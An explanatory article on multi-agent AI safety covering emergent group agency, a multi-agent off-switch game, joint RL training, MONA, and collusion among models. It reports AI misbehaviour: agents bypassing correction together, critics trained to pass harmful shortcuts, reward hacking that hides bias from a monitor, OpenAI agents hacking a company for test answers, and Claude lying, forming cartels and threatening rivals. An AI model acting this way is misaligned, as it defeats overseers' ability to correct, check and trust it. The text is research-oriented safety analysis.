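S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's contribution relative to an equal share, and I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A positive S means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions of all the agents do. S can also be negative when synergy exists, because information that several agents share is subtracted several times. Riedl therefore added tests on pairs and triplets of agents.

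He ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first only explained the game, the second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. He found signs of synergy under all three. Personas made the agents' behavior more distinct, and only the third prompt produced stable coordination around the group's error. Synergy and shared information predicted success only in combination. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends this approach for checking whether a group is more than the sum of its parts.

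However, this method would be poor at detecting synergy in any particular system. Only about 3.5% of the groups had individually significant results on the first measure, no more than expected by chance. The evidence for synergy became strong only when Riedl combined all the groups. The three prompts also had similar success rates, so better coordination didn't clearly improve play.

These tests detect coordination, which a group can have without a goal. Riedl notes that synergy also appears in very simple systems and is not evidence of sophisticated thought. He could check whether the coordination served the group's goal because he had set that goal. He used a single game, and some of his measures covered only pairs of agents, so they would miss patterns that require three or more.

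### When a group counts as an agent

Philosophers have asked a version of this question about companies, courts and committees. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right. On their account, an agent has representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. A group qualifies if its organization gives it all three and keeps them reasonably consistent.

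Voting can make a group inconsistent even when every member is consistent. Suppose three critics decide whether to delete a backup, and all agree that the system should delete it only if nobody uses it and the law permits deletion.

| Critic | Nobody uses it | The law permits deletion | Delete it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
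| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the critics accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can avoid such inconsistencies in every case. A group can stay consistent by voting only on the conditions and deriving the decision from the results. In this example, the system would then delete the backup, although two of its three critics would have kept it.

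List and Pettit conclude that one can't work out a group's attitude to a question just from its members' attitudes to that question. In a divided system, the scaffold's voting rule can therefore produce a decision that most of the models reject. One such decision doesn't involve a lasting goal, but if the system acts on many of them and keeps them consistent, its overall policy may be one that no component would choose.

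Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, apply similar ideas to AI, using the term "emergent agency" for new capabilities or goals that appear at the level of a group. A single termite can't build a mound and probably has no goal of building one, but assuming that the colony has this goal predicts its behavior very well. Likewise, moderation bots that each try to increase engagement or filter out disliked posts might together shift the political views of a social network's users. Agents that rely on one another to finish a task might also behave as though the group were trying to preserve itself.

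They acknowledged that this was speculative. They knew of robot swarms that build structures without central direction, but they didn't know of any case of collective agency among advanced AI agents such as language models.

There is now some evidence of goal pursuit by a system as a whole, but it is hard to interpret. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) discusses a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents hacked another company while looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI cleared the message board the agents were using without noticing it, and the agents eventually set it up again. The group's behavior was goal-directed, but getting the answers served the task each agent already had, so the incident isn't a clear example of a goal that only the group pursued.

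Anderson suggests two overlapping explanations for why the group behaved worse than its members might have alone. Contact with the others may have made each agent worse, or the group itself may be an agent that is less aligned than its members. Researchers could test this by giving one agent scripted messages from the others. If it misbehaves as much as it did in the real group, the first explanation is probably enough.

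### Agents that accept correction only when alone

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a system won't always accept correction, even if each of its agents does. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it prefers waiting for a person's approval to acting immediately or switching itself off.

They start with one agent that is unsure how much its action would benefit people. Its estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If it waits, a person who knows the true benefit u approves with probability

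e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means that the person makes more mistakes. Waiting is useful because the person will usually block a harmful action, but it also risks the loss of a good one. The agent prefers to wait when μ is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. It is therefore more willing to wait the less certain it is, and less willing the more mistakes it expects the person to make.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each control an advertising campaign. Each can launch its campaign despite the marketing manager's off switch, wait for the manager, or scrap the campaign. If only one campaign runs, it gets the whole budget. If both run, A's gets 40% and B's gets 60%, so the total benefit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Both agents want what is best for the company, but each expects its own campaign to produce a benefit of 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. The table gives A's estimate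 of the company's benefit, then B's.

| | B launches | B waits | B scraps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| A waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| A scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If B scraps its campaign, A prefers to wait, with an estimate of 0.49 instead of 0.48. B likewise prefers to wait if A scraps its campaign, so each agent is corrigible on its own. But if both are waiting, A can raise its estimate from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching, and B can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Once both have launched, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its choice alone, but both expect a worse result than if they had both waited.

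Each agent launches its campaign because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

The result doesn't depend on the thin margin of 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues show that, when the other agent launches, an agent's decision depends on the difference its own campaign makes to the total. For A this is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, with a mean of 0.38 and a variance of 0.32. A would wait only if the mean were at most 0.32/2 = 0.16. The same calculation for both agents shows that launching both campaigns is an equilibrium whenever one expected benefit is more than 0.3 and the other is less than −0.3, although an agent acting alone would wait at anything up to 0.5.

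The problem does not arise when the benefits of the two actions add up. The other agent's choice then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so an agent that would wait alone also waits in the group. This holds for any number of agents. In the cloud-bill example, the savings add up if the two machines are unrelated, but not if they back each other up, because switching off both could stop the service.

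The proof also assumes that there is one overseer and two agents with fixed beliefs, and that the agents choose simultaneously without communicating. It requires the agents to expect the overseer to make mistakes, because if the overseer always picked the best available option, waiting would be at least as good as any other choice. In an earlier version, Agrawal and colleagues used a different example, in which two nations' cyber-defense systems would each get a payoff of 6 if both waited and 3 if both acted. Both outcomes were equilibria, so communication might have been enough to reach the better one.

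The result involves no new goal and no language models. It shows only that testing agents separately can't establish that they will accept correction when they act together. The game also lets every agent override the off switch. If the scaffold runs nothing without approval, the agents can't launch early, and their incentive to do so matters much less.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

In November 2026, Anthropic described a divided system that pursued a demanding goal. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, took 28.7 hours to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

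The agents received 60 statements to prove, the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also had a one-sentence sketch of the classical approach, the necessary definitions, and 47 smaller results from a proof that Anthropic had produced in September. That earlier proof had taken dozens of agents 11 days, with a researcher directing them and a special platform tracking the remaining pieces. The new agents worked without either, claiming tasks and sharing notes in an ordinary database. They used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long.

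Removing the researcher and the platform was a little like blocking the team's usual route to its goal, and the team found another. The comparison is imperfect because the team also had a different model and already had the results from September. Some of the persistence also came from the scaffold, which sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going.

The run shows that dividing work among a thousand agents doesn't prevent sustained pursuit of a single outcome. If every agent worked for the whole run, the team did the equivalent of more than three years of continuous work by one agent. People assigned this goal, so the run isn't evidence that groups develop goals of their own.

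The division into lead and helpers existed in the agents' instructions and did little to limit what they could do, because every agent had the same basic tools, including a command line and the ability to propose changes to the shared proof. The limits came from isolation and from checks on the agents' work. Each agent worked in an isolated computing environment (a sandbox) with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit beforehand, a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterward, and a grader checked each submitted proof.

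Zhang and colleagues present the run as a sign that such teams can achieve ambitious goals within carefully designed safety boundaries. Mathematics is a favorable case because the agents used a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A company using such a system to cut its cloud bill could use the same sandboxes and command checks, but it would have no comparable way to check that the system hadn't deleted something the company will need.

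## What training the parts together does to the separation

A developer can give each component its own prompt, permissions and weights but still train them all on the same final score. Training on a shared score usually makes the system better at its task, but it can also teach a component to raise the score by neglecting its own role.

### One score for several models

Reinforcement learning for a divided system works in rounds:

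1. The scaffold runs the whole system on a task several times. The runs differ because the models choose their words partly at random.
2. A scoring program gives each run a reward R, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program adjusts each component's weights so that its outputs from high-scoring runs become more likely and its outputs from low-scoring runs less likely.
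4. The scaffold runs the system again with the new weights.

Suppose component k has weights θₖ and produces output aₖ with probability πₖ(aₖ | sₖ), where sₖ is everything it can see. The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises the expected reward J fastest. Under a shared outcome reward, it is

∇J (for θₖ) = E[R × ∇ log πₖ(aₖ | sₖ)]

If the component acts several times in a run, the second factor is a sum over its outputs. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula for a system of two language models.

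The second factor is the change in θₖ that would make the component's own output more likely, but the reward R is for the whole run. Training therefore reinforces any output that tends to raise the final score, whether through good work or through its effect on another component. If a critic blocks a harmful plan and the system loses reward as a result, the update makes the critic less likely to block such plans. The update also makes a planner more likely to mislead the critic again if doing so got a high-reward plan passed.

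A component also gets credit for successes it had nothing to do with. Over many runs this credit cancels out, because success follows an irrelevant output no more often than any other output, and what remains is the component's actual influence on the score.

### The shortcut game

Suppose a planner can write either of two plans to cut a company's cloud bill, and a critic passes or blocks the plan. The honest plan earns the team a reward of 0.6 if it passes. The shortcut earns 1 if it passes, perhaps because it cuts the bill further by deleting records that the company must keep. A blocked plan earns nothing. The developer could reward the critic either with the team's score or for judging plans correctly.

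| What happens | Team reward | Reward for correct judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic passes the shortcut | 1 | 0 |
| Critic blocks the shortcut | 0 | 1 |
| Critic passes the honest plan | 0.6 | 1 |
| Critic blocks the honest plan | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the share of plans that are shortcuts and p the probability that the critic passes a shortcut. To keep things simple, assume the critic always passes honest plans. The expected team reward is then

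J = qp + 0.6(1 − q)

A small increase in p raises J by q times that amount. So if the critic earns the team reward, training pushes it to pass shortcuts as long as the planner writes any. The push on the planner depends on p − 0.6, so training moves it toward shortcuts only when the critic passes more than 60% of them.

The table shows both probabilities over the course of training, which starts with a strict critic and a planner that writes shortcuts half the time. Each probability is a logistic function of one parameter, and training updates both parameters along the exact gradient with the same learning rate.

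| Shortcuts the critic passes | Plans that are shortcuts | Average team reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 30% | 4% | 0.59 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 14% | 0.64 |
| 94% | 50% | 0.77 |
| 99% | 97% | 0.98 |

At first the planner learns to write almost no shortcuts, because the critic blocks most of them. But the critic becomes more lenient as it trains on the few that remain. Once it passes more than 60% of shortcuts, the planner returns to them and eventually writes almost nothing else. In the first half of the table, a developer who inspected only the plans would think the system was becoming more honest.

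With exact gradients, the same thing eventually happens from any starting point where both probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. But real training uses samples, and when shortcuts make up 1.8% of plans, 86% of batches of eight plans contain none, so training could easily end at that point. The developer would then have a planner that seldom writes shortcuts and a critic that passes most of them.

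If the critic is instead rewarded for correct judgments, it learns to block shortcuts. The planner can still earn the team reward, but shortcuts now earn it nothing and honest plans earn 0.6, so it learns to write honest plans. Rewarding correct judgments requires someone who can tell which plans are shortcuts, at least in the training examples.

Some developers add role-specific rewards to the team reward, as in *Stronger-MAS*. In this game, if the critic earns an extra w for a correct judgment, it gets w for blocking a shortcut and 1 for passing it. It learns to block only if w is greater than 1, so the developer needs some idea of how much reward shortcuts could earn when setting w.

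### Which parts developers train

A developer can also leave the critic out of training. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) describes AgentFlow, a system whose four components all start as the same small model. The planner sets a subgoal and chooses a tool, and the executor runs the tool. A verifier then decides whether the system has enough information. If it does, the fourth component writes the answer, and if not, the planner takes another turn. Training changes only the planner's weights.

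A separate model scores each run 1 if the final answer matches the known correct one and 0 if it doesn't, and every planner decision in the run receives that score. The training program then subtracts the average score of a group of runs on the same question and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two runs out of eight succeed, each planner decision counts +1.73 in the successful runs and −0.58 in the others. After training, AgentFlow beat the best comparable systems by an average of 14.9% on search tasks, 14.5% on mathematics and 4.1% on science.

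Training only the planner does not make the verifier more lenient. But the planner adapts to the particular components around it, including their mistakes. In the shortcut game, a planner trained against a fixed critic that passes 10% of shortcuts would learn not to take them, unless it found a wording that the critic passed more than 60% of the time. The planner has less opportunity to exploit such mistakes in AgentFlow's tasks because each question has a known answer.

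The 2025 survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* lists several other systems that train one coordinating component and leave the rest unchanged. One of them trains a search planner with a reward for the final result and for a sensible plan, and a penalty for excessive planning. The same fixed model uses the plan and judges it, so the planner might learn to exploit that model's mistakes in both roles.

Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, applies the idea on a larger scale. Moonshot trained the orchestrator and kept the subagents' weights fixed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other case, among the public industrial ones it examined, where the developer disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Moonshot reported up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5,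 and later up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for Kimi K2.6.

Training an orchestrator to delegate can teach it to start subagents that add nothing. Moonshot's training therefore uses a measure called Critical Steps to distinguish real parallel progress from padding. Moonshot also freezes the subagents, so this training cannot make them more obedient to the orchestrator. By contrast, Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents as subagents contributed to their deferring to other agents.

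ReMA trains both a planner, which writes guidance for solving a mathematics problem, and an executor, which works out the solution. The simpler version uses separate weights for the two and trains one while the other stays fixed. Another version, in which the planner and executor have several exchanges, uses one set of weights for both roles.

| System | Components in training | Components that stay fixed |
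| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentFlow | Planner | Executor, verifier and answer writer |
| Kimi K2.5 | Orchestrator | Subagents |
| ReMA, one exchange | Planner and executor, alternately | The other one of the two |
| ReMA, several exchanges | Planner and executor together, in shared weights | None |

Wan and colleagues analyze the alternating version by treating the two models as parts of one larger model. Under idealized updates, the team reward never falls, and training ends where no change to either component alone would raise it. The shortcut game has two such endings, so the same components and rewards can produce an honest system or a dishonest one, depending on the order of training. If the developer fully trains the planner first, the planner stops writing shortcuts, and changing the critic would then not raise the reward. If the developer fully trains the critic first, the critic passes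 every shortcut, and the planner then writes only shortcuts.

Training both components improved performance modestly. On seven sets of mathematics problems, one model averaged 50.2% before training, 50.5% after ordinary training on its own and 53.1% after training as a ReMA pair. An older model averaged 20.1%, 25.5% and 26.7% under the same three conditions.

The planner's reward depended on how often the executor answered correctly, and the planner could raise it by solving the problem itself. To keep the roles apart, Wan and colleagues subtracted a point whenever the planner wrote an answer in the box that marks it as final. They also tried rewarding the planner when the executor's answers agreed with one another, right or wrong. The planner then tended to give away the answer despite the penalty, presumably by writing it outside the box, and the executor began checking the planner's solution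 instead of working one out. A typical phrase announcing such a check became 30 times as common as under the original reward.

The executor's checking may have been useful, but nobody had assigned it that job. If a company withheld its rules from the executor because it expected the planner to handle them, a similar reversal could leave the rules unchecked.

### Lazy agents

Joint training can also leave one component with almost nothing to do. In another ReMA experiment, the planner first chose whether to break the problem into parts, rewrite it, or give no guidance. A one-billion-parameter planner soon learned to give no guidance, which avoided penalties for bad formatting. An eight-billion-parameter planner learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem.

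Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found the opposite imbalance in the version of ReMA with several exchanges. After training, the executor often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written, so the planner did nearly all the reasoning. They called this kind of component a lazy agent.

The researchers measured each component's influence by blocking the model's attention to one step and recording how much this changed the probabilities of its next output. Both components had substantial influence before training, but the executor's shrank during training. The success rate on 500 mathematics problems was 75.0% before training, 74.4% after it, and 75.6% with a prompt discouraging trivial replies. These differences amount to three to six problems, so the evidence of laziness comes from the loss of influence and the blank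 turns rather than from the scores.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the cause to how the update divides each run's total by its number of turns. Suppose one correct run takes two turns and another takes eight. Each turn counts for a half in the short run and an eighth in the long one, so training reinforces the short run's turns four times as strongly. Runs with a lazy executor tend to be shorter. Zhang and colleagues say the bias also favors short runs when both fail, but under their formula each turn of a short failed run gets a larger penalty, so their explanation is more convincing for successful runs.

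Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. The researchers also added a reward for influence. They estimated a step's influence by comparing how likely the next step was with and without it, and averaged this over similar steps in other runs. Another reward encouraged the executor to discard its earlier work and start again when it had gone wrong.

Laziness is a serious failure for a company that wants a second opinion. If a critic learns to repeat the planner's judgment, the system still has two components but provides only one opinion. The company could test for this by giving the critic altered plans and checking whether its verdict changes.

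Rewarding components for their contributions has risks too. Anderson warns that agents might claim too much credit or conceal their work from others who could take credit for it. Rewarding components for their influence has a similar weakness, because a critic can change the next step as much by raising a false alarm as by finding a real problem.

Giving agents rewards that set them against one another isn't a safe alternative either. In a simulated competition between vending businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training that made the model resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared. This is good evidence that the training caused the behavior, although the agents were competitors rather than components of one system.

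### MONA, or rewarding a step before its results arrive

The best evidence that a developer can prevent such failures comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. MONA targets multi-step hacks, in which an early step sets up a later one.

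Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i to maximize the reward from that step and all later ones:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA trains it to maximize only

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must make the estimate without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, provided the overseer understands why each step is useful.

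In the shortcut game, suppose the overseer scores honest plans 0.6 and shortcuts 0.2. A planner trained on these scores learns to write honest plans even if the critic would have passed every shortcut, because the critic's later decision isn't used to update the planner.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA's training objective gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. The agent may still have an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of the current step. The theorem is about incentives, so a tendency already in the weights could still produce a hack.

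### The three tests

In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the test cases were correct, but not whether they were thorough. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward but wrote code that did better on tests it hadn't seen. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

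In the second test, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. It earned a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the label 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Without nationality, the best average reward was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

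With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no references to nationality in its summaries. The model had learned to describe English applicants, whom the labels rejected, more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh applicants. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

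The researchers also gave the summaries to a frozen copy of the original model. Early in ordinary training, the copy earned nearly as much reward from them as the trained model did. By the end, the trained model earned about twice as much, which the researchers take as a sign that the two steps had learned to work together. But the MONA model had a similar lead over the copy because it had learned to make good decisions from neutral summaries, so the lead alone doesn't show that the steps were coordinating.

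The third test was a four-by-four grid where an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that ordinary training produced this hack in 91.5% of games and the intended behavior in 7.7%. MONA produced no hacks and the intended behavior in 99.9%. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA made it stop, so MONA did more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

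### Where MONA fails

The overseer's approval has to come from a judgment of the step itself. In a variation of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision and used the resulting score as approval for the summary. The hack returned because the agent learned to slant its summaries to sway the frozen model. Freezing a component keeps it from learning to cooperate with a hack, but another component can still learn to steer it. This matters for systems like AgentFlow and Kimi K2.5, which also train one component on what happens after frozen components act.

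MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming test, the model could have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. MONA also resembles the approval rule for planners, which selected Boast, the plan that overstated how much the company would save. If the overseer believes the overstated figure, MONA will reinforce the plan.

Even when the restriction works, it can keep an agent from learning good strategies. In a 2016 match, AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because its overseer would not have approved it. In theory, perfect approval would make MONA as good as ordinary training, and approval based on an expert's prospects of success would make it at least as good as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues proposed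 MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could still detect and correct.

A company would probably need a trained model to supply much of the approval. Heath tried this in the camera game by training a model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or the hack. No hacks appeared, but the best agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. The trials ran for at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails at its task has little opportunity to hack it, so the absence of hacks is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

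MONA hasn't had a successful test with separate agents either. The same model took both steps in the programming and loan tests. Farquhar and colleagues also trained two agents to bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting that ordinary training would lead them to take turns winning at very low prices and that MONA would prevent this. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate, but under both methods they eventually returned to bidding up to their limits. Since ordinary training didn't produce the turn-taking, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

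### Choosing rewards for the cloud-bill system

To train its system, the company could reward the critic for agreeing with people who have carefully audited a sample of plans. It could reward the planner based on how a reviewer rates each plan before it runs, and the executor for carrying out the approved step correctly. None of these rewards would depend on the final bill, so the critic would not learn to pass harmful plans because they save money.

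Training on the year's final bill would also reinforce plans that protected the machines the system runs on, because leaving them on saves more over a year than switching them off, as the earlier calculation showed. If the company rewarded each plan separately, later savings would count only if the reviewer included them. The reviewer might still decide to keep the machines on, but would have to consider the question first.

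The company would lose some savings this way, since the planner would not learn to propose good plans that the reviewer undervalued. It could recover some of them by testing unusual plans on a small scale and showing the reviewer the results. But if those results determined the planner's reward, the company would be training on outcomes again, and a shortcut that did well in the tests could return.

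## Collusion and hidden communication between the parts

Joint training can teach a critic to approve whatever raises a shared score. Components that never trained together might still cooperate against the designer's intent, either by agreeing to do so or by adapting to one another as they work. Such collusion would undermine role separation, because components that collude provide little check on each other.

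### Agreement, coordination and sameness

In an explicit agreement, components exchange messages about what to do. The planner in the cloud-bill example might add a comment to its plan offering the critic an easier plan next time in return for approval. Tacit coordination requires no messages, because each component adjusts to what the others do. Two gas stations on the same corner may keep their prices high for years without the owners discussing it, because each owner has learned that the other will match any cut within the day. Copies of one model can also act alike without contact, because they respond to similar inputs in similar ways.

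| | What makes the components act together | What would disrupt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit agreement | Messages | Closing the channel |
| Tacit coordination | Seeing and responding to one another's actions | Hiding the actions, or ending the repeated dealings |
| Identical behavior | The same weights and similar inputs | A different model or different information |

Identical behavior is easy to mistake for collusion. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same time to build a game, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

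Agents can also fail to cooperate because they behave alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better when neither betrays than when both do. Anthropic's agents could talk to one another in this game, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which left them all much worse off. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

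When a critic approves a bad plan from its own copy, the two may have made the same mistake, as models often do, rather than colluded. The company is no safer in that case, but closing a channel between the critic and its copy wouldn't help.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Many researchers have assumed that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one. If so, dividing a system among them would add no safety. In 2022 Drexler argued that this depends on conditions designers can choose. He restated the argument in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, as part of a design much like his open agency model. The conditions are these:

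| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part |
| Defectors | It works even when some refuse | A single refusal ruins it |
| Similarity | The systems share histories and objectives | They have different histories and opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any two can exchange information | Information flows through a few limited channels |
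| Repetition | They decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each decides once and sees little |
| Knowledge | They all know that these conditions hold | They lack knowledge of their strategic situation |

Drexler's next premise is that the conditions in the right-hand column are practical and that designers have other reasons to want them. Several different proposers give better answers than one, and varied critics catch more errors. Limiting communication avoids unwanted dependencies, and using fixed models makes results more stable. He concludes that a group of individually untrusted systems could give trustworthy answers.

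He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that doesn't wouldn't refute him. But a company also has to know whether its own arrangement prevents collusion.

The first two conditions have to be considered together. Suppose each of five critics has an independent 30% chance of going along with a harmful plan. If all five have to approve, the plan passes 0.24% of the time. If a majority is enough, it passes 16% of the time, and if any one approval is enough, 83%. With a single critic, it passes 30% of the time, so adding critics can make collusion much harder or much easier, depending on the approval rule. One reader made a similar point about dictators, who keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. If the five critics are copies that always decide alike, the plan passes 30% of the time under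 every rule.

### Do different goals prevent cooperation?

Yudkowsky objected that systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate, even with different goals, if it left them all better off. Each could work out how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. People couldn't take part because they can't predict such systems well enough.

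Another reader replied that systems with different goals would compete for the same resources, so they would be no more inclined to help each other than to help people. Whether rivalry prevents cooperation depends on the payoffs. Suppose two systems each value control of some resource at 1, and value anything else, including being shut down, at 0. If they help each other avoid shutdown and then toss a coin for the resource, each expects 0.5, which is better than the 0 from being shut down. Now suppose their goals are exactly opposed, so that a win for one is worth −1 to the other. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as being shut down, so neither has a reason to help.

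Drexler's condition about opposed objectives therefore requires more than variety. Yudkowsky thought that building two systems with exactly opposite goals would take far more control over trained models than anyone has. But a company only needs to oppose its planner and critic on one question, which it can do by rewarding the critic for finding faults that lower the planner's reward. It is uncertain how closely the models' goals will follow their rewards.

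Yudkowsky also worried that such a critic, whose job is to detect deception, has to think about deception and about other minds. He preferred a single system that thought only about engineering, with an alarm that went off if it began to think about minds at all. Kirchner and colleagues' work gives this worry some support, since the training that strengthened their critics also produced a model good at fooling people.

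Drexler thought that dismissing a whole class of designs required something like a theorem, but he had seen only general remarks about smart entities. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He granted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted they would be powerful enough to matter. This was Soares's dilemma again, and Drexler gave much the same answer as before.

### Copies, channels and common knowledge

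Other objections concern whether designers can meet the conditions with real models. One reader pointed out that copies of a model may have no reason to defect against one another, and that nobody knows how to train a model to treat its copy as a stranger. Drexler accepted that a designer must sometimes count several copies as one source of information. He added that limits on communication still work against copies when their scheme depends on something only one of them has learned, and that a proposer and its critic need not be copies.

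The same reader doubted that anyone could restrict communication among models deployed on the internet, or keep models ignorant of their situation after training them on a large share of all written text. Drexler answered that each objection removes one obstacle to collusion and leaves the others. His answer is reasonable as long as the obstacles fail separately. Using one model for every role removes several at once, because the components then have the same history, the same knowledge and probably the same way of interpreting a vague message.

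These systems usually use one base model in every role and pass plain language among a few components, evidently because designers find this cheaper and easier than assembling varied systems with narrow channels. This is a problem for the premise that the conditions hindering collusion arise naturally. A company can still follow Drexler's recommendations, but it will usually have to do so deliberately.

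Another researcher, who found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups, thought that two systems left to interact freely would become more likely to collude as they became more capable. This concern may apply to a planner paired with a single critic.

### When sellers can keep prices high

Economists have studied a simple version of this problem. Suppose n sellers offer the same product and have the same costs, and all buyers choose the lowest price. If the sellers all charge the price a monopolist would, they split the monopoly profit Π, and each gets Π/n per round. A seller that charges slightly less takes nearly all of Π for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no seller makes a profit from then on.

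The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a seller values a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. Keeping the price high is worth

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (Π/n)/(1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth Π. Collusion can therefore hold if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With three sellers, δ has to be at least 2/3 (about 0.67), and with eight, at least 7/8 (0.875). Suppose Π is $240 and δ is 0.8. Three colluding sellers would each get $80 a round, worth $400 over time, which is more than the $240 from undercutting. Eight would each get $30 a round, worth only $150 over time, so each would earn more by undercutting.

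One can also read δ as the chance that the game continues for another round. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and the condition is that this average is at least n. For example, three sellers need an average of at least three rounds, and eight sellers need at least eight.

The formula supports Drexler's points about the number of participants and repetition. With a single round, δ is 0 and no group of two or more can sustain collusion. Poor visibility also makes collusion harder. If the others take three rounds to notice a price cut, the cheater collects Π three times and the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Three sellers then need a δ of about 0.87, or eight rounds on average, and eight sellers need about 0.96, or 23 rounds.

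This is a condition for collusion to be possible, but it doesn't predict that sellers will collude. Pricing at cost in every round is also stable, since no seller can gain by being the only one to change its price. To learn what language models do, researchers have to let them set prices.

### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two language-model agents set prices for competing products over many rounds. The agents couldn't communicate, but each saw past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents soon settled on prices well above the competitive level.

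Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far prices rose above the competitive level. When the prompt included a reminder that a price below the competitor's would usually sell more, the agents charged less, but still more than the competitive price. In their notes, agents often listed avoiding a price war as a reason to keep prices up. A company that tests a divided system with one prompt should be cautious about relying on the result after rewriting the prompt.

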